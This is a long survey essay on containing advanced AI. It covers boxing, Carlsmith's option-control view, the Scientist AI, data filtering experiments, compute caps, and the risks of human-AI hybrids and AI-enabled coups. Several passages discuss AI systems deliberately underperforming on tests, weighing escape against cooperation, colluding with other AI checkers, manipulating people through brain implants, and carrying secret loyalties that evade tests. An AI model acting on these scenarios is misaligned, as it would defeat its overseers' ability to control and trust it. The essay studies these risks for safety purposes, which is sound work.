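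Critics of the report object that human attackers have already defeated some of the safeguards it recommends. For example, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose computers had no connection to the internet. If people could do that, a superintelligence presumably could too. Vermeer and Heitzenrater can fairly answer that they recommend several layers of defence, and that Stuxnet got past only some of them. But they have not shown that the layers together would stop an attacker far more capable than the makers of Stuxnet.

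The critics also think the report underrates how quickly AIs could advance. Engineers would have to keep reassessing their defences as AIs improved, which could take years. If AIs went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, the defences would be out of date before engineers had finished installing them.

Scale is also a problem. The report is largely about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence that can already attack it. Such protection would be very valuable if it worked, because it would apply regardless of who built the AI or whether it was following its own aims or a criminal's orders. But the defenders would have to protect power stations, water supplies, weapons, self-driving cars and much else, and the attacker could choose the weakest target. If 1,000 targets each had an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them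 held would be only 37%. Governments would also have to pay for all this while many of their leaders doubt that the danger exists.

The number of targets matters less if the AI needs to breach many of them at once. An AI that had to get through five independent defences, with a one in ten chance at each, would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. A takeover may therefore be preventable even though the critics are right that nobody can protect everything. That depends on whether a single breach would be enough, which neither side has established.

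### AIs near human level

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more doubtful about containing a superintelligence, but he thinks containment could be very useful before one exists. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), he distinguishes controlling an AI's motives from controlling its options. He thinks pessimism about boxing has led researchers to pay too little attention to options, especially for AIs near human level.

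In his framework, an AI turns against people when its best way of doing so looks better to it than its best way of cooperating. An imperfect box can therefore be enough to deter it. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. It has a reason to try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10%. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it will keep cooperating, even though a box with that chance of failure would not normally be considered secure.

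The same box would fail if the AI valued cooperation at only 1, because it would try to escape whenever its chance of success was above 1%. Carlsmith therefore also wants people to consider rewarding AIs for cooperating. He thinks rewards are most likely to work with AIs that are too weak to take what they want, and whose wants are modest enough for people to satisfy.

Carlsmith's main worry about containment is that a very capable AI might use strategies that people could not have thought of, or could not recognise while they were under way. Even a defender of equal skill can be at a disadvantage. He imagines two equally good robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender may realise there are far too many ways to steal it, most of which would look innocent until it was too late.

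Carlsmith thinks defenders would need superhuman help against a superintelligence, and he is very sceptical of any safety plan that has to succeed without it. An AI near human level has fewer strategies that people could not detect. Chalmers had already allowed for an initial period in which people could safely observe early systems, and Carlsmith hopes to use such a period. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to disempower humanity, given its defences, but capable enough to improve those defences greatly. People would contain these AIs and have them work on making later ones safe. Carlsmith considers this one of humanity's most promising options.

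It may be hard to tell whether an AI is in that range, because AIs do not improve evenly across skills. A model could be worse than most people at organising a week's work but better than anyone at finding flaws in software. Even if its average ability were close to a human's, containment would depend on its skill at finding flaws. An AI might also perform badly on purpose when tested.

The plan has another weakness if defenders who need superhuman help use some AIs to check the work of others. If the defenders do not trust the checkers either, they are relying on the AIs not to cooperate with one another. If the AIs did cooperate, a group strong enough to stop any one member from seizing power might also be strong enough to seize it together.

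Keeping the AIs from communicating would make it harder for them to coordinate, but might not prevent it. Two people who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock without having agreed to, and AIs might find a shared plan in a similar way. Copies of the same model would be especially likely to, since they would reason alike. If a checker had a one in 1,000 chance of letting a dangerous action through, ten independent checkers would almost never all let it through, but ten copies that always made the same decision would do so one time in 1,000.

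Carlsmith thinks untrusted AIs could still give some useful help, but he calls relying on them to contain a superintelligence "extremely dicey". He therefore wants people to depend on containment only temporarily. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, people would have to use earlier AIs' work to learn how to give an AI motives they can trust.

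## The view that limits should be built in at creation

A box protects people only while somebody maintains it, whereas a limit built into the AI itself could keep working without maintenance, even in a stolen copy. Supporters of this approach have proposed withholding goals or dangerous knowledge from an AI, capping the computing power that goes into it, and giving it fixed rules of conduct. These limits fail in different ways, so success with one is little reason to trust another.

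### An AI without goals of its own

An AI without goals has no reason to leave its box, so Bostrom's argument that escape would serve almost any goal does not apply to it. Chalmers thought such an AI might pose fewer risks than an autonomous one, at least with a responsible person in control. He was unsure that anyone could build a very capable version, because the best way to reach high intelligence might be to develop general intelligence rather than skill at set tasks.

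The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available observations, and estimate how probable each theory is. Another part would answer questions by consulting all the theories, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Suppose it is 75% sure of a theory on which a drug helps 80% of patients, and 25% sure of a theory on which the drug helps only 40%. Asked whether the drug will help a particular patient, it would put the chance at

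0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%

Current language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues worry that this can produce an AI with aims of its own, or one that tells people what they want to hear. The Scientist AI would only try to describe the world accurately. The researchers also want to use it to check the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was below a limit people had set.

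But someone else can supply the missing goal. A short program could query the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The system itself would still have no goals, but the combination would behave like an agent. Many agents in 2026 have roughly this structure, with a program that repeatedly calls a model. Withholding goals from a model therefore protects people only if they also control what others build around it.

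### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this limit more directly by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models had the same design and read the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but differed in what the researchers had removed from that text.

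To filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon, the researchers listed 6,178 technical terms and removed documents that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a second AI model checked the suspect documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

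The researchers tested what the models knew with public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. The test was easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other AI models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the answer choices alone, so the researchers dropped those questions.

On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the most heavily filtered one scored 35%. In another version of the test, where the models had to judge each answer choice separately, they scored 36% and 24%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. It averaged 55.5% on four tests of general ability, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model.

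The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 24,000 scientific papers on the removed subjects. This training used 305 million tokens, counting repeats, and made 10,000 small adjustments to the models' parameters. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers had also taken unfiltered models and suppressed the knowledge after training. Those models recovered it quickly, even when the further training used only unrelated encyclopedia articles.

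This is an advance on earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models had originally read. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. The right texts are harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. The limit therefore works best against people who have computers but lack the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account, EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, claims only that filtering resists tampering and does not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

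The limit was much less effective when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They used another AI to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models, which had not learned the subject, scored close to chance. When given the relevant summary, they could read it and scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. An extra safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject stopped the filtered models from using the summaries. No combination of safeguards remained effective when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the models further.

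O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it to them. That answer works well when one passage contains everything the person wants to know, but less well if the model can read a thousand papers and combine them. They also suggest that a company could use the result by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for users it trusts.

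Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Removing toxic text from training data has not consistently made models harder to turn to bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. If they are right, a developer could not give an AI good aims by deleting every story about machines that rebel against their makers.

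### Does ignorance last in larger models?

A more capable model might work out what its developer removed from its training data. GPT-2, an early language model, did something a little like this when it picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model trained with tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

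Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. But even in their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, about $80 of further training restored the lost performance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning harder by suppressing an unwanted subject while the model learned everything else. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up as it did after filtering alone. That would deter some people, but it would raise a $100 cost to only about $2,000.

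The reason for the resistance is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may not come from the missing knowledge at all.

All these models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and none was likely to reconstruct a missing science by reasoning. Rathi and Radford found an encouraging trend, but it concerns how well models learn a subject from text, which is a different ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open problems whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data, and what to do about dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer networks is to defending them. The second problem is especially awkward for containment, because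 an AI that can find flaws in its customers' software may be able to find them in its own box, and a developer could hardly remove that ability and still sell the useful skill.

### Capping computing power

A developer who cannot tell which knowledge is dangerous might limit the whole AI instead. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes doing this by law. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and he chose to limit computing power because officials can count it. He measures it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Under his proposal, no AI's output could depend on more than 10^27 operations in total, and no AI could run at more than 10^20 operations per second. A computer running at the maximum speed would reach the total in about four months.

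The total covers more than the last round of training. If a large model generates training data for a small one, the small model's total includes the large model's training. Otherwise a developer could stay below the cap at every stage while passing the results from one model to the next. The speed limit is instead meant to stop an AI from operating too quickly for people to keep up, the advantage Vinge gave his prisoner.

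Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the specialised chips, because only a few companies make them. The chips could contain locks that disable them unless they regularly receive permission to keep running, much as a phone company can disable a stolen phone.

A cap on operations limits what an AI can do only if developers cannot get much more out of each operation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need about a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same result. At that rate, after *t* years a fixed cap of 10^27 operations would allow results that would have taken 6^*t* × 10^27 operations at the start.

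| Years after the cap begins | What a fixed cap of 10^27 admits, at the original efficiency | Cap needed to cancel the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

After two years, the fixed cap would allow the equivalent of 36 times as much computing. To cancel the gains, governments would have to lower the cap below 10^25 within three years. Aguirre wants developers to start reporting their models to a regulator at that level.

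Aguirre anticipated the problem and calls both caps "adjustable as appropriate". He would let an international agency lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if this seemed safe. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he notes that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same were true of the most capable AIs, he writes, "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long". Ho and colleagues' estimate is more than twice as high. At that rate, the countries in the agreement would have to accept a sixfold cut every year, and each cut could outlaw models that had been legal the year before.

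Developers can advance the frontier with much less computing than the cap allows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap, so the cap would probably have allowed all of these models, although Aguirre's method might count some computing that Kaplan's figure leaves out. This does not mean the cap has failed, because Aguirre meant it to stop superintelligence and none of these models is superintelligent.

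The sixfold rate may not continue. The cap might even slow it by limiting computing, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But Aguirre's cap applies to each AI separately and does not count trial models that people build and discard. A company could still run as many small experiments as it could afford, and use what it learned to get more out of its allowed computing.

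### Rules of conduct

The best-known rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), in which robots must protect people from harm, obey orders unless that would harm someone, and protect themselves unless that conflicts with either duty. Two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool, not knowing that the area is dangerous to it. The robot is expensive, so its makers have given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It approaches until the danger outweighs the order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling the pool without breaking any of its rules.

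Asimov's engineers could put rules directly into the robot, but developers of language models mostly have to teach rules through training, for example by rewarding a model for refusing certain requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports an argument that such training often adds restraint without removing the underlying ability. That would explain why a few hundred steps of further training can undo the restraint, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted thousands of steps.

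A company can also enforce its rules from outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic could therefore restrict the public version without making a less capable model, but anyone who stole the underlying model would also get the restricted abilities.

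This arrangement has a clear advantage over filtering. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist may need some of the same biology, and a company can give access to the laboratory and refuse the terrorist only if some version of its model contains that biology. Maiwald and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers train a model so that the sensitive knowledge collects in a small group of parameters, then delete that group from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. If this worked well enough, a thief who stole only the public version would not get the knowledge.

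### Would limited AIs lose to unlimited ones?

Vinge objected that competition would favour machines without strict rules. He did not explain why such rules would be so great a disadvantage, but one reason might be that rules broad enough to prevent many kinds of harm also block useful work. A rule against explaining how to make nerve agents hardly affects honest users, but it prevents only one kind of harm. A rule against doing anything that might injure a person would prevent far more, but an AI that followed it could not help a surgeon, so a hospital would buy a different one.

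The filtering experiments are evidence against Vinge's view when the limits are narrow. The filtered models were about as good as unfiltered ones at everything else, and cost almost the same to train. A company that removed a few dangerous subjects would probably lose few customers.

His argument is stronger for limits on autonomy. If one company's AI can only answer questions, the customer has to pay someone to act on the answers, while a rival's agent does the work itself. Unfortunately, autonomy is also what developers should withhold if they worry that an AI will pursue its own aims. A cap on computing has the same problem, because it is meant to stop developers from building the most capable systems.

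Aguirre replies that his caps would apply to everyone, so no company would lose business to a rival that ignored them. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by AIs that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. A developer whose AI lacked one of these properties could qualify for ordinary liability, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. This might make limited AIs more profitable than those with all three properties.

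Vinge doubted that laws could do this. He thought that even if every government feared superhuman machines, their economic and military advantages would be too great to give up, and that banning them would only ensure that someone else got them first. Chalmers heard a similar view at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such an AI. They thought that if it did, a foreign power would be more likely to build one first.

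This reasoning assumes that whoever builds the machine will be able to use it. Aguirre disagrees, because he expects a superintelligence to take power from its makers, so that building it first would bring no advantage. If the American and Chinese governments both believed this, each could have a selfish reason to stop, and they would mainly need a way to check on each other. If either thought it could control the result, it would have a reason to cheat. The case for a worldwide limit therefore depends partly on persuading governments that the sceptics about control are right.

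### Abilities that people add afterwards

Even if every developer accepted limits, a limit set at creation is designed for the model as it was when its makers finished it. People then connect the model to tools, give it memory that lasts between tasks, and train it on new material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still get it through tools such as online search. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information once they were given a passage containing it.

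Memory can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a chemistry assistant that knows nothing about nerve agents keeps notes on the papers its users show it. After a year, the notes might contain much of what its developer removed from the training data, even if nobody intended this and each note was useful. Retesting the original model would not reveal this, because the knowledge would be in the notes.

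A developer can try to prevent this by refusing to connect certain tools, inspecting the memory, and keeping the model on its own computers so that nobody else can retrain it. These measures are a form of boxing because they restrict the model's contact with the outside world, so a built-in limit may need a box to preserve it. The limit also makes the box less critical, because an escaped model that lacks a dangerous ability can do less harm, at least until it acquires the ability elsewhere.

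Some models have no box because their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. The developers cannot recall the copies or control what people connect to them. A built-in limit is then almost the only protection they can provide, and it lasts until somebody decides that removing it is worth the effort. Built-in limits offer even less protection in a human-AI hybrid, because no developer chose what the human would know or want.

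Chalmers also had a more general reason to think that limits on an AI's capacities would be unstable in the long run. He expected that people would eventually create AIs with abilities like their own, if only by emulating a brain, and would then enhance them. However well the limits on earlier systems had worked, people would then have to deal with autonomous AIs. He therefore said little more about limited AI and turned to what values an AI should have.

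Chalmers's argument shows that limited AIs will not be the only ones, not that the limits on any particular AI will wear off. It leaves open how useful limited AIs could be in the meantime. He saw a case for developing limited systems first, as a step towards less limited ones. It is too late to do this for AIs at the level of 2026, because companies already sell autonomous agents. Developers could still do it for superintelligence, by building something like the Scientist AI and using it to study and check more autonomous systems before making them any more capable.

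## The view that human-AI hybrids are harder to control

Boxing and built-in limits are both hard to apply to a hybrid, because its human part walks about freely and had no designer. The full argument that a hybrid is harder to control than an AI alone has six premises:

- The human part is already outside any box, with a body, money and contacts.
- A person has no moment of creation at which anyone could set limits, and can replace the AI part with another.
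- The person who ought to guard the AI belongs to the system that needs guarding.
- Human motives include rivalry.
- Other people may find it hard to tell a hybrid from an ordinary person.
- A person has rights that a program lacks.

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Vinge argued for the premise about rivalry in a single paragraph, and a blogger has argued for a version of the premise about boxes. The other four premises are closer to common-sense observations than to claims anyone has defended against objections. Writers have worked out two related dangers much more fully. Governments could use brain implants to stay in power forever, and a small group could use obedient AIs to seize power.

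Whether hybrids are harder to control depends largely on what counts as one. The technology consultant Roger Clarke (2005) requires the person and the machine to form a new entity that can do significantly more. A connection between them, or even a partnership that benefits both, is not enough, so a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would not qualify. Clarke deliberately considered only individuals, not groups, companies or government agencies, although the argument that hybrids are harder to control fits these better than it fits most individuals.

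### The human part is already outside

A boxed AI has to get past its gatekeeper to affect the world. An AI in a hybrid already has a human partner who can rent an office, hire staff and open a bank account, so it does not need to escape if the partner will do what it suggests.

This is also true of an oracle, whose keepers may act on its answers. In a hybrid, though, the human has more output to check and comes to trust it more. A keeper who reads one answer a day has time to think about it and ask somebody else. An analyst who approves 300 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each. After a few months in which nearly all the actions were fine, the analyst will probably spend less.

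In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav worries that an AI able to send signals into a person's nervous system might take control of the person and use them to start copies of itself on other computers. People have some defences against manipulation by speech, because their ancestors lived among others who tried it, but they have had no such practice with signals sent directly to the brain. Developers could restrict the connection to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but niplav doubts that this would be safe, because the brain does not consist of separate modules. The restriction would also make the connection less useful.

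Nobody has tested whether an AI could control a person by stimulating their brain, and niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience. There is evidence that electrical stimulation can move a limb or bring on an emotion. Making someone rent a data centre would be much harder, because it takes weeks of planned action among people who know them. An AI that could do this would need a very detailed understanding of that particular brain.

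An implant that only reads brain signals does not raise this worry, as niplav accepts, although it might help an AI learn about human psychology faster. Moving a cursor and typing by thought, the first examples in the Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024), require only reading. But *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that systems that both read from and write to the brain will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade. Some would work in a closed loop, in which software monitors a patient's brain activity and adjusts the stimulation by itself. The patient would not approve each adjustment and might not notice it.

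### When the guard is part of the system

A patient whose mood an implant has changed will find it hard to judge whether the change was good. People who work with an AI agent have a milder version of this problem. Suppose an agent summarises all the documents an analyst receives, then proposes what to do about them. If the analyst checks the proposals against the summaries, the agent is in effect checking its own work, and even an honest analyst could miss a serious error.

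The usual remedy is to have someone else check. If a colleague compared a random 5% of the summaries with the original documents, and the agent had distorted 50 of them, the chance that the colleague would see at least one distorted summary is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This assumes that the colleague recognises a distortion and does not use the same agent to look for it. The person in a hybrid is therefore a poor guard, but need not be the only one. The premise is strongest when the hybrid includes everyone who might check the AI, such as a company whose managers and auditors all rely on it. People outside a hybrid can also fail as guards, sometimes because they start wanting to protect the AI.

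### No moment at which to set limits

A developer can test and limit a model before releasing it, but nobody can do this with an adult who already has goals, knowledge and friends. It may also be unclear when a person and an AI become a hybrid. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for improvements to what people can do with computers, and thought most of the developers working on it did not recognise it as such. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. That partnership had no clear starting date on which an inspector could have examined it and decided whether to allow it.

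In *The Artilect War* (2001), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis imagined owners of household robots asking whether to cap machine intelligence at a level where robots would be useful but not a threat. Hybrids would make such a cap harder to apply, because a person and ten AIs together might be well above it even if each AI was below it.

A person can also switch to another model when one refuses to help. Suppose ten models are available, each with an independent 90% chance that its limits will withstand a determined user. The chance that all ten withstand that user is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The person can also give a model knowledge that its developer filtered out.

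However, if the AI part is replaceable, people who want to control the hybrid can also remove it or substitute a safer one. The analyst who loses an agent is an ordinary analyst again. Limits on the AI part would also be hard to avoid if every sufficiently capable model had them, as Aguirre wants. Whether a hybrid can escape built-in limits therefore depends less on the person than on whether somebody offers an equally capable model without them.

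### Rivalry

Vinge concluded that amplifying individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". He had hoped to find it a safer route to superhuman intelligence than building a machine, and it would at least let humans take part. But he reasoned that humans evolved over millions of years in which losing a competition could be fatal, and still tend to see competition that way. He thought much of this was unnecessary in the modern world, where losers can copy the winners' methods or work for them. A mind that engineers built from scratch might lack this evolved tendency and be much more benign.

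This premise reverses the usual assumption that a human in the system makes it safer, but it is easy to overstate. Vinge wrote only that a new kind of mind "might possibly" be more benign, and evolution gave people sympathy and loyalty as well as rivalry. If Bostrom is right that more resources help with almost any goal, an AI could also compete with people without feeling rivalry. And developers do not build language models from nothing in Vinge's sense, since they train them on human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry.

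niplav ranks the dangers the other way round. Superintelligent humans might become "drunk with power" or fail to cope with what they discovered, but niplav still expects them to be less dangerous than a superintelligent AI. The disagreement is about which starting point is better. Vinge compares an amplified person with a well-designed machine, while niplav compares one with a machine whose aims may have nothing to do with human welfare. Both could be right, since a machine with good aims would be safer than an ambitious person, and a machine with bad aims might be much worse. Neither writer offers evidence about how much power changes people's motives.

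Vinge gave a reason to doubt that amplifying only kind and trustworthy people would be enough. He thought a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it was great enough, with the person it had been. If it had little in common even with its former self, its original kindness might not last. He did not think this was inevitable, and the best outcome he could imagine was still one in which humans became their own successors and remembered where they came from.

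### Recognising a hybrid

Hybrids that pass as ordinary people would be difficult to control because nobody would know whom to watch. In his later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis focuses instead on the resemblance between cyborgs, people who add machine components to their own brains, and "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. He predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists want to build them, the Terrans want to prevent it, and the Cyborgs hope to turn themselves into artilects bit by bit. To a Terran, de Garis writes, an advanced Cyborg differs little from an artilect.

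He bases this on estimates that a human brain processes about 10^16 bits per second and that a future artilect small enough to hold in the hand could process 10^40. If such an artilect were attached to a brain, the brain would do only about one part in 10^24 of the combined processing. The hybrid might look like a person, but nearly all of its thinking would happen in the machine. In his scenario, the Terrans therefore plan to kill both Cyborgs and Cosmists before either group becomes too powerful, which leads to a war that kills billions.

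The Terrans in this story can evidently recognise Cyborgs, because the attack draws closer as Cyborgs become more common in daily life. The paper therefore supports the claim that an advanced hybrid would be as dangerous as an AI, but not the claim that it would be hard to find. The figure for the artilect also depends on de Garis's expectation that computers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, which ordinary computers in 2026 are still far from doing.

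Concealment is a more realistic worry when people communicate remotely. Someone who receives an email usually cannot tell whether a person wrote it alone, edited an agent's draft or never saw it. Implants are harder to hide because surgeons have to put them in and hospitals keep records. A hybrid's output may also reveal it. If a lawyer who used to draft two contracts a day starts drafting 400, clients and competitors will guess how, so the lawyer can keep the secret only by giving up much of the advantage.

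### Rights

An operator can pause, copy, inspect or delete a program at will. In most countries, the police need a legal reason to search or detain a person, and unusual ability does not qualify. Boxing a human-AI hybrid as a precaution would mean imprisoning a person without trial, though the same precaution seems prudent for an untested AI.

But the rights belong to the person and do not automatically extend to the AI. A court could order a company to cut off a customer's access to an agent without touching the customer. Cutting off an implant may require surgery or take away an ability the person depends on, and such cases are also legally difficult. Rights also protect people from the abuse of controls, so a government that could ignore them would be a larger problem than the one it had solved.

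### Six premises and four kinds of hybrid

The premises do not apply equally to every hybrid. People have bodies, rights and some rivals with or without an implant. A premise supports the argument only if the feature it describes makes the combined system harder to control than the person and the AI would be separately. The table applies that test.

| Premise | Implant that moves a cursor | Person with an agent | Organisation run with AI | Emulated or enhanced mind |
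|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human part is outside the box | No, the software only moves a cursor | Yes | Yes, with more people and money | Yes for an enhanced person, no for a boxed emulation |
| No moment to set limits | No, regulators examine the device first | Yes, if unlimited models are available | Yes, staff and models both change | Partly, since an emulation has a first run but inherits its motives |
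| Guard is part of the system | No, doctors and engineers can check it | Only if nobody else checks | Often, if managers rely on the AI's reports | No, if other people keep watch |
| Rivalry | No, it adds almost no power | Yes, if the agent adds much power | Yes, within and between organisations | Yes, this is Vinge's case |
| Hard to recognise | No | Yes, at a distance | Partly, since outsiders may not know who decides | Yes, at a distance |
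| Rights | Yes, if removal needs surgery | For the person, not the agent | Partly, but courts can restrict or dissolve it | Yes for a person, unsettled for an emulation |

The cursor implant is physically the closest of these combinations but meets only one premise, while an organisation run with AI meets most of them without a connection to anybody's brain. Control depends on how much power the AI adds, and whether anyone outside can check what it does and remove it. Physical closeness matters mainly when it makes removal harder or lets the AI act directly on the brain. An implant that did both would be much closer to the organisation in the premises it meets.

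Emulations complicate the argument that hybrids are harder to control. An emulation would have human motives and might have a claim to human rights, but its operators could box it like other software. They could also copy it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a living person. An emulation could therefore be easier to contain than an enhanced person and much more dangerous if containment failed.

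The organisation's column also needs a qualification, because organisations have always been able to do things no single member could, and to change their staff without changing their aims. Societies have long experience of controlling them, with mixed results. An organisation becomes a new kind of problem when AIs replace so many of its members that the usual methods of control, such as questioning employees or relying on one of them to report a crime, no longer work.

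### Implants as an instrument of rule

Jack Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could raise the risk of a totalitarian government that lasts indefinitely. In this argument, which first appeared in 2020, a government that controls the implants can more easily control the people who have them, and nobody can restrain that government.

Dissent among citizens and officials is one of the main dangers to a dictatorship. Existing surveillance can record what people do, but a careful opponent can still hide their views. An implant that read enough of the brain might reveal those views. One that could also stimulate the brain might punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, or suppress the anger behind it. A government that could do this to everyone would have little to fear from a rebellion or a coup. Rafferty thinks stimulation is a greater threat than reading the brain, because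 a government could use it to prevent dissent and would not need to detect it.

Rafferty considers it extremely unlikely that cochlear implants, which restore hearing, affect this risk at all. But Rafferty is concerned that companies will develop much more capable devices for good medical reasons, collect data from users' brains to improve their products, and then have to hand the data over to governments.

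The 2020 version of the argument included a rough estimate for the next hundred years. It put the chance that people develop and widely adopt sufficiently advanced interfaces at 70%, and the chance that some countries then use them to control their populations at 30%. The remaining steps were that totalitarian rule spreads around the world (5%), reaches everyone (90%) and lasts indefinitely (90%). The product is

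0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9%

A less cautious set of guesses gave 5.4%. Most of the difference comes from the second and third steps, for which there is hardly any evidence, so the calculation is more useful for showing what would have to happen than for its result. The estimate also assumes a starting point that is a long way off, in which governments control something like a fifth of their citizens through such implants. Very few people have them in 2026.

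The best part of the argument is that even a rare failure becomes serious if it is permanent, which does not depend on those numbers. Today, democracies sometimes become dictatorships and vice versa. Suppose that 1% of democracies fall each year and 2% of dictatorships recover. In the long run, about a third of countries will be dictatorships. If implants reduced the recovery rate to zero and democracies kept falling at the same rate, about 63% of the countries that started as democracies would be dictatorships after a century, and eventually all of them would be.

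This assumes that implants would make a dictatorship permanent, which is doubtful. Rulers would have to either trust the people who operate the system or implant them too. Rulers also die, and their heirs might fight over control of the system. Foreign governments could intervene, although nuclear weapons would discourage them. A government might also get much of the same benefit more cheaply by using AI to analyse data from phones and cameras.

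### A small group with obedient AI

Most discussion of containment is about an AI that works against its owners. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger include a separate category for an AI that serves malevolent people. One of their examples is a doomsday weapon for blackmailing the whole world. They place this category among the cases in which both the human and the AI have agency, and attribute dangers in that group to AI safety researchers or to a lack of safety research. That explanation makes sense for an AI that has misunderstood its instructions, but when an AI helps a criminal exactly as asked, the research that teaches AIs to obey may have succeeded.

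According to an article in Scientific American, people who use advanced AI maliciously are a more likely near-term danger than an AI that runs out of control. A box gives little protection against such people if they own the box.

Forethought, a research organisation, examined the most serious version of this view in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 80% chance of cooperating. The chance that all of them do is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If AIs could do the work of 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperated would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the need for help protects a society.

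Forethought's paper describes several ways this protection could disappear. The head of a government or company might replace staff with AIs that are loyal to that person rather than to the institution. Someone who helps build an AI might give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to find, and the AI could then spread through the army or the civil service. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AIs that are much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons design.

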